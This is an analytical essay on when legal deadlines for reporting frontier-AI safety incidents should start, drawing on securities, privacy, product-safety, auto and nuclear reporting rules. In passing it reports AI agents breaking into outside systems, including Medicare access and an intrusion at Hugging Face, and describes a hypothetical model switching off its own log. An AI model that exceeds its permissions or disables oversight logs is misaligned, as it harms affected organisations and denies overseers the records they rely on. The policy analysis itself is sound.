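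The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) comes closest to a general theory. The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper describes incident reporting as "reactive, triggered by a specific event that meets defined criteria", and says near-misses and early warning signs should go through voluntary channels. It argues that overly broad definitions would produce so many reports that they "obscure genuinely actionable signals". It does not discuss whether the clock should run from actual or constructive knowledge, but its description of reporting fits actual knowledge much better.

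The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an information-sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. Its members have exchanged information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. Under a constructive-knowledge clock, a warning from one member could become evidence of what the others should have looked for from that day on. A company's lawyers might then prefer that it not receive such warnings, which would be bad for safety. A legislature could reduce the problem by barring the use of shared warnings as evidence, but that would exclude some of the best evidence of what a competent developer would have checked.

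The reply that a legislature can require searching separately is harder to accept because some of the same organisations oppose mandatory audits. *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (Chamber of Progress and eight other signatories, 2025) left the bill's reporting clock alone but objected to its annual independent audits. The outcome in California was similar. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 already counted its 15 days from "discovering" an incident in July 2025, when the committee proposed yearly outside audits from 2030. By September, the legislature had dropped the audits, one of several changes made to satisfy opponents, and kept the discovery clock.

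### Four business days from a decision

Two American rules on data security show how an actual-knowledge clock works in practice, and they start it at different points. The first comes from the SEC, the US securities regulator. In 2023 it added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the form on which public companies announce important events between their regular reports. The item covers "material" cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. It works as follows:

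1. The company discovers an incident. It doesn't owe a filing yet, but it must now decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material.
2. Somebody makes that decision. The SEC lets the company choose whether this is the board, a committee or one or more officers.
3. If the answer is yes, the company has four business days to file a description of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and of its likely effect on the business.
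4. If some of this information is missing, the company says so and files an amendment within four business days of obtaining it.

The US Attorney General can postpone the filing for up to 30 days if disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. Extensions can bring the total to 120 days, and the SEC can grant more.

The fourth step addresses the Frontier Model Forum's fear that short deadlines for reporting AI failures will produce "premature and unreliable reports" if they are set as if the company had already found the root cause. A rule can avoid this by requiring little at first and updates later, as Item 1.05 does.

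The SEC originally proposed that companies judge materiality "as soon as reasonably practicable after discovery". Several commenters thought this would push companies to decide before they had enough information, and others found the wording too ambiguous to comply with. The SEC changed it to "without unreasonable delay" because it accepted the first concern but still wanted to stop companies from avoiding disclosure by postponing the decision.

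Item 1.05 requires companies to do hardly any searching for incidents. When an incident happens on another firm's systems, for example, a company generally need not inquire beyond its usual channels with that firm. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, but the wording refers to their processes "if any", so a company with none can say so.

Under this model, the clock for the invented AI developer would start on 15 June, when the safety committee reached its conclusion, so the report of 18 June would be on time. An official challenging the report's timing would have to argue that the developer was unreasonable to take 26 days to decide after the engineer saw the gap on 20 May.

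### Thirty days from the first day anyone knows

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chose an earlier starting point. Its *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) amended the Safeguards Rule, which applies to financial institutions under FTC jurisdiction. Since 13 May 2024, these institutions have had to report any event in which someone acquires unencrypted information about at least 500 customers without authorisation. They must report it as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after discovery.

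The FTC's rule defines discovery as the first day on which any employee, officer or other agent of the institution knows of the event, apart from the person who committed the breach. Two financial trade bodies, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association and the Bank Policy Institute, asked the FTC to start the 30 days when an institution "determines" that an event has occurred, because the word implied more certainty than "discovery". The FTC refused. It expected institutions to work out quickly whether somebody had taken unencrypted data and how many customers were affected, so the dates of discovery and determination should be close together.

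The FTC could expect this because it had simplified the definition of the event that institutions must report. An earlier draft required a report only if misuse of the data had occurred or was reasonably likely, and the FTC concluded that institutions could avoid reporting by underestimating the likelihood. The final rule no longer asks institutions to make that judgment. It also presumes that anyone who gained access to the data acquired it, unless the institution has reliable evidence to the contrary.

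If the gap in the log had been a reportable event of this kind, the invented developer's 30 days would have started on 20 May and ended on 19 June. Its report would have arrived one day before the deadline. If the committee had met on 25 June instead, the deadline would already have passed, but under the SEC's model the clock would only just have started.

The FTC's version looks better for AI, since a committee can't postpone the deadline by meeting later. But it depends on an event that a junior employee can recognise. An engineer can tell that a model has entered another company's system, but well-informed people could disagree for weeks about whether the model has demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", as California's deception category requires. A legislature that wants the FTC's clock would therefore need to define some incidents by observable facts, such as unauthorised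 access to an outside system. It could also copy the FTC's presumption by treating such access as reportable unless the developer has reliable evidence that it was harmless.

### Do early triggers produce empty reports?

Defenders of a late trigger often say that an early one will overwhelm the regulator with reports of trivial incidents. The best-known test of this claim is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

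In Britain, then still an EU member, the Information Commissioner's Office received around 14,000 breach reports in roughly the first year of the law, against about 3,300 the year before. It required the organisation to take action in only about 17.5% of the cases it had closed, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine. In September 2018 a deputy commissioner said that the office's breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week, and that about a third were from organisations that decided, after talking to the office's staff, that they had nothing reportable. Across Europe, notifications rose from about 247 a day in the law's first eight months to 363 a day in the year to January 2025, according to annual surveys by the law firm DLA Piper.

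Some of this is clearly over-reporting, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. A report that leads to no order against the company may still be useful, because the authority may learn about a new kind of attack or find that the company has already dealt with the problem. More importantly, the European clock starts at awareness, which is a form of actual knowledge, so the over-reporting probably came from the short deadline, the low threshold and the fear of fines.

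The American experience also supports this. Item 1.05's trigger is about as late as a drafter could choose, and companies still filed early. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC's director of corporation finance, asked companies to use a different item of the form for incidents that were immaterial or that they were still assessing. According to *Cyber Incidents* (2024), a summary on TheCorporateCounsel.net, he thought immaterial incidents filed under Item 1.05 could confuse investors. A company that files early under the other item must still decide, without unreasonable delay, whether the incident is material (Gerding, 2024).

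A constructive-knowledge clock could make this worse, because developers would have a reason to report every odd result in case a court later said they should have recognised an incident. This effect is plausible, but none of these figures measures it.

The number of reports also depends heavily on which events count. Industry commenters warned the FTC of an "overwhelming number of reports". After excluding encrypted data and setting the threshold at 500 customers, the FTC estimated that about 115 institutions would report each year, at a labour cost of about $330 per report. There are far fewer frontier developers than financial institutions, and under the present definition of a critical safety incident a state office may receive almost no reports. Volume would become a serious problem if a law covered every case of an agent exceeding its permissions, since one developer can run billions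 of tests. The Frontier Model Forum is right about that, but the precise definition it proposes would help equally no matter when the clock starts.

### Putting off the conclusion

A company can avoid a determination-based deadline by not making the determination. The SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay", which rules out deliberate stalling. Its examples include a board committee that puts off its decision past the time it normally takes to convene, and a company that revises its procedures to support a delay, perhaps by extending the deadline for assessing an incident's severity. A company also can't always wait for a full investigation, because it may already know enough to decide if attackers have reached its most important systems.

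But the examples of stalling are all departures from a company's own habits. The SEC says that "adhering to normal internal practices" and disclosure controls is enough to demonstrate good faith, so a company that has always been slow could argue that it had not delayed. The phrase would work better with a fixed limit, such as a rule that the developer must decide within ten days of the first report from its staff.

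The phrase also fits poorly with the 55 days between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access at OpenAI and the company-wide response. By the company's account, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the agents' message board in early July, so they had no decision to postpone. To call this unreasonable delay, an official would have to show that failing to tell the leaders counted as delay. The FTC's rule avoids that argument because its clock starts when any employee knows of an event the rule covers.

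Defending actual knowledge on grounds of fair notice and then relying on the word "unreasonable" is somewhat awkward. But a court applying the SEC's phrase has a known starting date and a record of the facts the company had, and it has to judge how long a decision should have taken. That is much easier than guessing what a search that never happened would have found.

Even this judgment needs a date of discovery. The SEC first proposed that companies disclose when they discovered the incident. One commenter objected that this date could mislead readers if a company detected an incident long before learning the fact that made it material. The final rule asks only for the incident's material "timing". An AI regulator could address the objection by requiring both the discovery date and the date the company concluded the incident was material.

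### Choosing not to look

The other way to keep an actual-knowledge clock from starting is to avoid learning of the failure. The American legal doctrine of *wilful blindness* partly addresses this by treating a person who deliberately avoids confirming a suspected fact as if they knew it. The leading modern case is Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011.

SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer would infringe any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha sold the fryers to an American company for resale. Under the law,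 Pentalpha was liable for inducing infringement only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent.

The court held that wilful blindness was enough if the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer helped to satisfy both requirements. The court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, where a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but didn't. It rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as too loose.

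Suppose the invented developer's engineer had told her manager that the model was probably switching off its log, and the manager had ordered her to stop reading the logs so that nobody would have to report it. That would meet both requirements, and a court could treat the company as knowing from about that day. This assumes the court would apply the doctrine to a reporting statute. The doctrine has a long history in criminal law, but the American AI laws are too new for anyone to have tested it under them.

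Now suppose that the company had never reviewed its logs and nobody had thought about what they might contain. Nobody believed that this model had probably disabled its log, so the first requirement isn't met, however careless the company was. The second isn't met either, because nobody took any step to avoid finding out. Only a constructive-knowledge clock would start for this company.

The harder cases lie between these two. After OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and sent notices to 100 outside organisations, another developer with similar agents might well believe that its own logs probably contain at least one break-in. If it then decides not to check them, a prosecutor could argue that it is wilfully blind. The developer would answer that it suspects break-ins in general but no particular incident, and that doing nothing isn't a deliberate action. Courts have faced a similar dispute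 in patent cases over companies that forbid their engineers to read other firms' patents. In Motiva Patents v. HTC (2019), a federal court in Texas allowed a claim of wilful blindness based on such a policy to proceed, but other district courts have found similar allegations insufficient.

The doctrine of wilful blindness therefore probably covers a developer that cancels a review because of what it might find, and may cover one that adopts a general policy of not looking. It does not cover a developer that is sincerely unaware of a failure. If nobody at OpenAI suspected the Medicare access before the company's review found it, the doctrine would not have made the deadline any earlier.

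## The case for starting the clock when discovery was reasonably possible

A constructive-knowledge clock covers a developer that is sincerely unaware of a failure because it never looked, which a wilful-blindness rule does not. The argument for this clock starts with the people exposed to the failure, because a model that breaks into other organisations' systems does the same damage whether or not its developer has read the logs. An actual-knowledge clock could not have shortened the roughly 55 days before OpenAI learned of the Medicare access.

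Few people outside the developer can look for failures. Outsiders sometimes find what agents leave on public websites, as researchers did with the wiki posts, but only the developer has the full logs, the weights and the unreleased models. Regulators of other industries face the same problem. O. Kevin Vincent, then chief counsel of the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told the car industry's lawyers that manufacturers were the first line of defence. "We don't have analysts, but your clients do," he said, according to Safety Research & Strategies.

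An actual-knowledge clock can also treat a careful developer worse than a careless one. Suppose two large developers have the same reportable incident under California's rule. One reviews its logs every week and finds the incident on 17 April. It reports the incident on 5 May, three days late, and faces a fine of up to $1 million. The other never opens its logs, learns of the incident from a newspaper on 1 October and reports it on time on 10 October. If the clock had started on 17 April, when the second developer could reasonably have discovered the incident, its report would have been 161 days late.

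Even a company that did not know about a failure, and so could not report it, could have looked for it. The law often holds people responsible for things they would have noticed with ordinary care. If a customer slips on something that has been on a shop floor all morning, the shopkeeper usually can't escape liability by proving that none of the staff had seen it. In a 1911 Massachusetts case, a passenger slipped on a banana peel on a railway platform. The peel was black, dry and gritty, and the court accepted this as evidence that it had been there long enough for a careful employee to have removed it.

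Constructive knowledge can also be easier to prove. Under an actual-knowledge clock, an official has to show that a particular person at the company knew about the incident, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. Under a constructive-knowledge clock, the official only has to show that the information was there and that a competent developer would have found it. The standard also rises without new legislation. If most developers start using a better log monitor in 2027, a court can expect the others to have used one too, whereas a statutory list of required tests has to be amended repeatedly.

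These arguments have not prevailed in the main AI laws. New York's reasonable-belief trigger comes about as close to constructive knowledge as any in those laws, but several older reporting rules go further.

### Diligence as a test for people who sue

The rules on how late a person can bring a lawsuit have long used the idea of "reasonable diligence". A limitation period that starts at the injury is unfair to someone who can't yet know they were injured. Under the *discovery rule*, courts instead start the period when the injured person discovered the injury or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

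The US Supreme Court took an important step towards this rule in Urie v. Thompson (1949). Tom Urie had worked on steam locomotives for about 30 years, breathing in silica dust from the sand they used for grip. He became too ill to work in 1940, learned that he had silicosis, and sued the following year. The railroad argued that he had sued too late because he must have contracted the disease more than three years earlier. The court refused to penalise his "blameless ignorance" and started the three-year period when the disease became apparent.

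In Merck v. Reynolds (2010), the court interpreted a securities statute that gave investors two years to sue from "discovery of the facts constituting the violation". Investors sued the drug company Merck in November 2003, claiming that it had misled them about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. Merck replied that investors had reason to investigate by November 2001, citing evidence that included a published drug trial and a warning letter from the US drug regulator. The court held that "discovery" included what a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered. But it also held that the two years did not start as soon as investors had reason to investigate, because even a diligent investor might need longer to find the facts. The court found that the investors had sued in time.

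With AI too, an odd alert or a gap in a log is a reason to investigate, and the constructive discovery date should come later, when a competent investigation would have finished. A California prosecutor might also cite Merck to argue that "discovering" a critical safety incident includes what the developer should have discovered. The argument is probably weak, because the Supreme Court relied on the special meaning that "discovery" had acquired in cases about limitation periods, and courts are wary of reading penalty statutes broadly.

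Courts apply the discovery rule to the injured party, out of sympathy for people who couldn't have known about the harm, but they expect those people to have been diligent. A reporting rule applies the same test to the party whose product caused the harm. This is fairer in one respect, because a developer can examine its own model far more easily than Urie could examine his lungs or investors could examine Merck's files. But Urie had symptoms and the investors had a published trial, while a developer may have had nothing comparable to prompt an investigation.

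### Health data

In American law, the clearest example of a deadline that runs from when an organisation should have known about a problem is the rule on medical privacy breaches. The rule covers hospitals, insurers and others that hold health records, and their contractors. *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew about it or "by exercising reasonable diligence" would have known. The organisation then has to notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days.

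The eCFR's *§ 160.401 Definitions* defines reasonable diligence as the "business care and prudence" expected of somebody in a similar position who was trying to comply with the law. This is fairly vague, but the Department of Health and Human Services added some detail in commentary that the law firm Bricker Graydon reprints in *HIPAA Regulations*. The department says an official should consider whether the organisation took reasonable steps to learn of breaches, and whether there were signs of a breach that somebody trying to comply would have followed up. It also suggests looking at how similar organisations behave.

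The rule also helps officials by requiring notices to patients to include the date of discovery, if known. California and New York don't require that date in AI incident reports. The organisation also has the burden of proving that it sent every required notice, or that no breach occurred. If a legislature copied that burden of proof for AI, a developer accused of reporting late would have to show that it had looked properly, which would be difficult without a record of its testing.

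In practice, enforcement has not depended much on working out what someone should have known. The department's first settlement over late notification, in 2017, was with Presence Health, an Illinois hospital network that paid $475,000. The discovery date came from the company's own account, which said that staff had found in October 2013 that paper operating-room schedules were missing. The company then took more than three months to tell the department.

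The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule is similar. It covers health apps and other companies that hold personal health records outside the medical privacy rules, and its 60-day period starts when the company knew or reasonably should have known of a breach. The FTC's Safeguards Rule for financial institutions has almost the same wording but leaves out "reasonably should have been known", so the agency has used both starting points for much the same kind of event.

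The FTC first enforced the health rule in 2023 against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. GoodRx had sent its users' health information to Facebook, Google and other companies without permission, and it agreed to pay $1.5 million. Because GoodRx had installed the tracking software itself, no one had to estimate when a diligent company would have discovered the disclosures.

### Consumer products

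The rule for consumer products is more specific about time. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a dangerous defect. This is close to New York's reasonable-belief trigger, because the duty to report starts only when the company has the information. But in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the CPSC also treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by taking due care to check whether complaints were true.

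The commission starts counting when information reaches an employee who could be expected to understand its significance. The information should ordinarily reach the person responsible for reporting within five days. The company can then investigate for up to ten days, or longer if it can show that this is reasonable. After those ten days, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule, the commission treats the company as knowing everything a diligent investigation would have found. The company must report within 24 hours of having enough information to support the conclusion. Weekends and holidays don't count towards these limits.

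For the invented AI developer, the full allowance would be 16 working days from 20 May, when the engineer saw the gap in the log. The report would have been due around 11 June, so the 18 June report would have been about a week late. If a customer had complained about a gap in the model's log on 12 April and nobody had followed it up, the deadline would have been in early May, before the engineer had seen anything. The CPSC's version deals well with complaints that a company ignores, without asking experts to imagine an ideal testing programme.

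Customer complaints were the main evidence in United States v. Mirama Enterprises (2004). For much of 1998, customers told the company that its juicers had broken apart in use and thrown out pieces of plastic and metal, but the company did not report the problem until that November. A federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 penalty.

The CPSC's approach is legally vulnerable because the section of the statute that creates the reporting duty does not mention due care. The commission presents these rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, as its interpretation of that duty. It can point to the statute's section on civil penalties, which presumes that a company knows what due care would have revealed, but that section determines who can be fined, not when a report is due. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations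 of ambiguous statutes, so a court could now more easily reject this one. A legislature that wants a constructive-knowledge clock for AI should write it into the reporting duty itself rather than rely on a regulator to interpret "discovering" that way.

### Cars

Carmakers must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. Read literally, this rule would let a manufacturer avoid reporting by never making the determination. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1983), the government claimed that GM had known that 1.1 million of its 1980 "X-cars" had defective brakes, which could lock the rear wheels too early. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that a manufacturer's duties begin when it determines, *or should have determined*, that its vehicles have a safety defect.

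GM nevertheless won the case. In *U.S. v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled after a trial that the government had not proved the defect. The principle survived, and NHTSA still cites it, but the case shows that an official must prove there was a fault before asking when the company should have found it. With an AI model that misbehaves only occasionally, proving the fault might take up much of the case.

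For years afterwards, NHTSA had trouble getting GM to report promptly. CNN/Money's *Gov't safety agency* (2005) reported on a then-record $1 million fine for a late recall of 636,000 vehicles with faulty windscreen wipers. In the accompanying documents, regulators complained that GM had repeatedly delayed reporting defects. Vincent later warned the industry's lawyers that a manufacturer could not postpone the five-day period while a problem passed through several committees.

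The ignition-switch scandal was much worse. In some Chevrolet Cobalts and other small GM cars, the switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and stopped the airbags from working. GM started recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 claims for deaths. Several earlier dates were available:

- In 2002 a GM engineer approved the switch even though it did not meet the company's own specification.
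- By 2005 customers were complaining that their cars stalled while moving, but GM's engineers classed this as an inconvenience and not a safety defect.
- In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash connected the position of the switch with the failure of the airbags, and a copy of his report was in GM's files.
- By about spring 2012, as GM admitted in a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, some of its staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags.

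Prosecutors used the date in 2012 by which they could show that people at GM actually knew. A constructive-knowledge clock could plausibly have started in 2007, because someone had worked out the connection by then and GM only had to read his report. The complaints of 2005 would support an even earlier date, but NHTSA also had complaints about these cars and twice decided not to open an investigation. GM could have cited those decisions to argue that the problem wasn't obvious, although it had much more information than the regulator.

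GM's engineers made much the same mistake as OpenAI's staff did in 2026. They saw the behaviour but classified it as something that nobody had to report. Constructive knowledge is useful here because a company can't use its own misclassification as a defence.

### Twitter's four days

The most detailed account of how a regulator can move a discovery date is in the Irish Data Protection Commission's December 2020 decision against Twitter. The decision is especially relevant because the GDPR's 72-hour clock starts when an organization becomes aware of a breach, and the regulation has no wording about when the organization should have known.

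The breach came from a bug in Twitter's Android app. Some users had protected their tweets so that only approved followers could read them. If these users changed the email address on their account, the bug made their tweets public without their knowledge. Twitter traced the bug to a code change made on 4 November 2014 and identified 88,726 affected users in Europe.

Two companies in the Twitter group were involved. Twitter International Company, in Dublin, was legally responsible for European users' data and had to report breaches. Its American parent, Twitter Inc., processed the data for it. The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Twitter International Company* (2020) sets out what happened after an outside researcher reported the bug through a scheme for people who find security flaws:

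| Date | Event | Deadline if the 72 hours started here | Report of 8 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | A contractor receives the researcher's report | 29 December | 10 days late |
| 29 December | The contractor labels the bug low-risk and sends a ticket to Twitter Inc. | 1 January | 7 days late |
| 3 January 2019 | Twitter Inc.'s lawyers decide that it may be a personal data breach | 6 January | 2 days late |
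| 7 January | The Dublin company's data protection officer hears about it at a weekly meeting | 10 January | 2 days early |

Twitter Inc.'s instructions required staff to add both its lawyers and the data protection officer to the incident ticket, in one step called "Escalation to Legal". Because the lawyers were already involved, the staff assumed this step was done, and nobody told the officer. The Dublin company argued that it became aware only on 7 January and had therefore reported well before the deadline.

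Helen Dixon, the commissioner, disagreed. She accepted that a company normally becomes aware of a breach when its data processor reports it. But the deadline exists to let regulators protect people quickly, and on Twitter's reading a company could escape it if its processor never reported the breach. She held that the responsible company has "constructive awareness" through its processor when the process between the two companies is ineffective or somebody fails to follow it. Twitter ought to have known by 3 January at the latest.

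Twitter objected that this ignored the ordinary meaning of "aware" and would make companies strictly liable for their processors' delays. Dixon replied that if the process worked properly, the clock would still start only when the processor reported the breach. Her reply is not entirely convincing, because she accepted that the mistake was isolated but still found it sufficient for constructive awareness. This test is stricter than reasonable diligence, since a company could apparently choose a good processor, write sensible instructions and still be late because one engineer skipped a step.

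Dixon was more cautious about the delay between 29 December and 2 January, when nobody at Twitter Inc. looked at the ticket. Twitter explained that three of the four days were holidays. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021), its summary of the case, does not accept this as a reasonable excuse because risks to users don't stop for holidays. But Dixon did not estimate when the lawyers would have seen the ticket if someone had read it promptly. She kept the date on which they actually reached their conclusion, which avoided guesswork.

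The commission fined Twitter $500,000, or about €450,000, after the joint board of European regulators directed it to increase its proposed fine. The fine also covered Twitter's poor records. The officer had learned of the breach orally, nobody made a written record at the time, and Twitter's main incident report did not explain the delay. Inside Privacy noted that the investigation took a little under two years and led to a decision of nearly 200 pages. The two sides disagreed over four days, in a case with dated tickets and a cooperative company.

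The phrase "constructive awareness" makes the ruling sound like a stronger precedent for a duty to search than it is. Twitter Inc.'s lawyers had recognised a possible breach by 3 January, so the commission only had to attribute their knowledge to the company in Dublin. Lawyers at Goodwin Procter drew a similar lesson in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Goodwin Procter Discusses “Constructive Awareness” of Processor Data Breaches Under the GDPR*, emphasising that companies can't use their processors' failures as an excuse. The inquiry also did not examine whether Twitter should have found the bug during the 215 days it had been exposing tweets under the GDPR before the researcher reported it. Some other European regulators wanted the commission to consider Twitter's security duties too, but their joint board found too few facts in the file to decide whether Twitter had breached them.

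Dixon's decision relied heavily on duties specific to the GDPR and does not bind the European AI Office. But the deadlines in the EU's AI code also start when the provider becomes aware of an incident. If a developer's parent company or security contractor recognises an incident and fails to pass it on, the developer would be unwise to assume that its clock hasn't started.

### What fixed the earlier date

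In all of these cases, the evidence for an earlier date was something that already existed, and usually a person had already seen it:

| Case | Evidence for an earlier date | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence Health | Staff noticed that schedules were missing | The hospital network |
| GoodRx | Its own tracking software | The company |
| Mirama's juicers | Customers' complaints | The company |
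| GM's ignition switch | Complaints, engineers' records and a trooper's report | GM's engineers and its files |
| Twitter | A researcher's report and the lawyers' assessment | A contractor and the parent company |

None of these regulators or prosecutors had to argue that a company should have run a test it never ran, and that the test would have revealed a fault nobody had noticed. This may be partly because officials choose cases they can win, and documents make cases easier to win. The health-data rule is broad enough to cover an organisation that never looked for breaches, but a legislature can't cite these cases as evidence that courts are good at working out what a search would have found if someone had done it.

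Carmakers must also keep producing the kind of evidence that makes reconstruction possible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*, they must send NHTSA figures on warranty claims and reports from dealers and staff, as well as consumer complaints. An AI developer may receive nothing comparable about a model it uses only internally.

The precedents fit some AI failures much better than others. OpenAI's case resembled Twitter's, because OpenAI's team saw unauthorised internet access in May but failed to tell the right people. Starting the clock when discovery was reasonably possible would work there, but so would starting it when any employee actually knew.

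The Medicare access is a harder case. OpenAI had a record of it among billions of runs, but nobody had read it. The closest parallel is a hospital that stores logs of who opened which patient's file and never checks them. A separate federal security rule requires hospitals to review such logs regularly, so a court can start by finding out how often competent hospitals do this and whether an ordinary review would have caught the breach. A court could do something similar for AI logs, but it would also need evidence that the monitors available in June would have recognised the access as a break-in.

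The precedents help least with a fault that has not yet shown itself. GM's switch was easier to check even before anyone complained, because an engineer could have measured the force needed to turn it and compared the result with the specification. In March, the hypothetical developer had no log entry to read and no agreed measurement to make on its model. One expert would say that a competent tester would have tried the prompt that triggers the behaviour, and another would say that nobody would have thought of it before April. The court would have to choose between them even though nobody had run the test, and even good testers can miss hidden faults in models.

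A legislature could therefore adopt a narrower constructive-knowledge clock, modelled on the CPSC's treatment of complaints. The clock would start when a developer would have recognised the incident through a reasonably diligent review of the logs, alerts, complaints and staff reports it already had. In the invented case, it would start on 17 April, when a weekly review would have found the gap, and there would be no argument about March. The rule would also cover the Medicare access if a competent review would have found it.

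The narrower clock would give developers a reason to keep fewer logs, because a company can't be faulted for failing to read records it never made. Twitter kept its logs for a limited time and could not identify anyone the bug had affected before September 2017, nearly three years after the bug began. A law that judges developers by their records would also have to specify which records they must keep and for how long.

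## The case for a separate duty to look

The third option combines a duty to search for failures with a reporting deadline that starts when the developer actually knows of one. Developers would have to do a minimum amount of testing, monitoring and log review, and keep the logs. Auditors would check this work, and developers would report to the authorities regularly, even when they had found nothing.

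Suppose the law had required the developer in the invented case to review its logs every week. By 20 May, when the engineer happened to see the gap, the company would have missed five reviews, beginning with the one due on 17 April. An inspector could prove this by showing that no records of those reviews exist, without asking experts what a review would have found. The reporting clock would still start on 20 May.

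The inspector could also have visited in March, before the model had switched off any log, and found that the company had no review process. Nobody can enforce a constructive-knowledge clock until someone has found a fault. A search duty also gives developers fair notice, because the law states which reviews are required and developers can schedule them.

If a rule had required developers to review each month's agent logs by the 15th of the following month, OpenAI would have examined the Medicare run of 18 June by 15 July. That is four weeks before 12 August, the latest possible date on which it learned of the access. Its reviewers might still have missed the break-in, but they would have checked the logs without a scandal at Hugging Face to prompt them.

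### Reports that fall due without a discovery

If the law requires developers to report what they find but doesn't set a minimum for how hard they must look, they may search less. Arnold and Llerena make this argument about risk assessments. For example, one developer might run ten demanding tests on a model it uses internally and get three worrying results, while a competitor runs one easy test and gets none. The first developer has to report its results to the state, and the competitor looks safer because it tested less. A legal minimum would make both run the demanding tests. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for uncovering a problem. That would help officials follow trends across the industry, but they couldn't use an anonymous report to check on a particular developer.

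Regular reports have advantages over reports tied to a model's release. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that they save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a launch. They can also cover models that a developer never releases. One of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, so a rule requiring reports only at release would not have covered it.

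California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are reports of this kind, and an official can tell from the date alone that one is late. But an incident that happens just after one summary could go unreported for three months, which is too slow for anything urgent. The law would still need a separate reporting deadline for serious incidents.

The summaries would be more useful if developers had to state on the form how many agent runs they had logged, how many they had reviewed and by what method. A developer that had reviewed none would have to say so or lie. The form could also include questions about how long each problem had gone unnoticed and whether staff had seen anything similar before. Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to answer both questions about the Hugging Face intrusion. They point out that some state laws restrict what a state may pass on from its assessments of internal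 use, so a warning sent to a state office might not reach the federal officials best placed to act on it.

### How the American nuclear rule works

For decades, the American nuclear industry has had separate rules for looking for problems and for reporting them. The reporting rule, Part 21 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, dates from 1977 and covers plant operators and suppliers of safety-related parts and services.

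The eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* distinguishes a *deviation* from a *defect*. A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents or an approved design. It becomes a defect if an evaluation finds that it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. If a valve arrives slightly thicker than the order specified, that is a deviation. It is a defect only if the extra thickness could create such a hazard, for example by making the valve stick when operators need to shut down the reactor.

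The rule then works as follows:

1. Somebody finds a deviation that might be hazardous and completes the document that first identifies it. Part 21 defines this completion as "discovery".
2. The company has 60 days from discovery to evaluate the deviation. If it can't finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days, describing the problem and saying when the evaluation will end.
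3. If the evaluation finds a defect, the company has five working days to tell a director or responsible officer.
4. The officer has two days to notify the NRC by fax or telephone, and 30 days to send a written report. The report must include the date on which the company obtained the information.

The SEC's rule lets a company argue about how long a reasonable decision should take. The interim report solves this problem, because a nuclear supplier that hasn't decided after 60 days has to tell the regulator so.

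The periods would be much too long for AI agents. If the OpenAI team that saw unauthorised internet access around 26 May had written it up the same day, an interim report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. An AI law could use the same sequence but allow only a few days for each step.

Starting the clock with a document gives inspectors a date they can check, but it also gives the company some control over that date. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012) reports that some suppliers thought discovery couldn't happen until they had confirmed that the problem was a deviation and started to evaluate it. Inspectors cited suppliers for getting the timing wrong, and in some cases the NRC learned late about substantial safety hazards. NRC staff considered starting the clock when someone opens the document instead of when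 someone completes it.

The NRC never made that change. Its staff ended the rulemaking in April 2016 on the commissioners' instructions and issued guidance two years later, according to *Status of Recommendations* (2018), a follow-up by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General. Licensees don't have to follow the guidance, which is now in its second version, the NRC's *Evaluating Deviations and Reporting Defects and Noncompliance* (2024). The NRC amended Part 21 again in March 2026, but the rule still defines discovery as completing the document.

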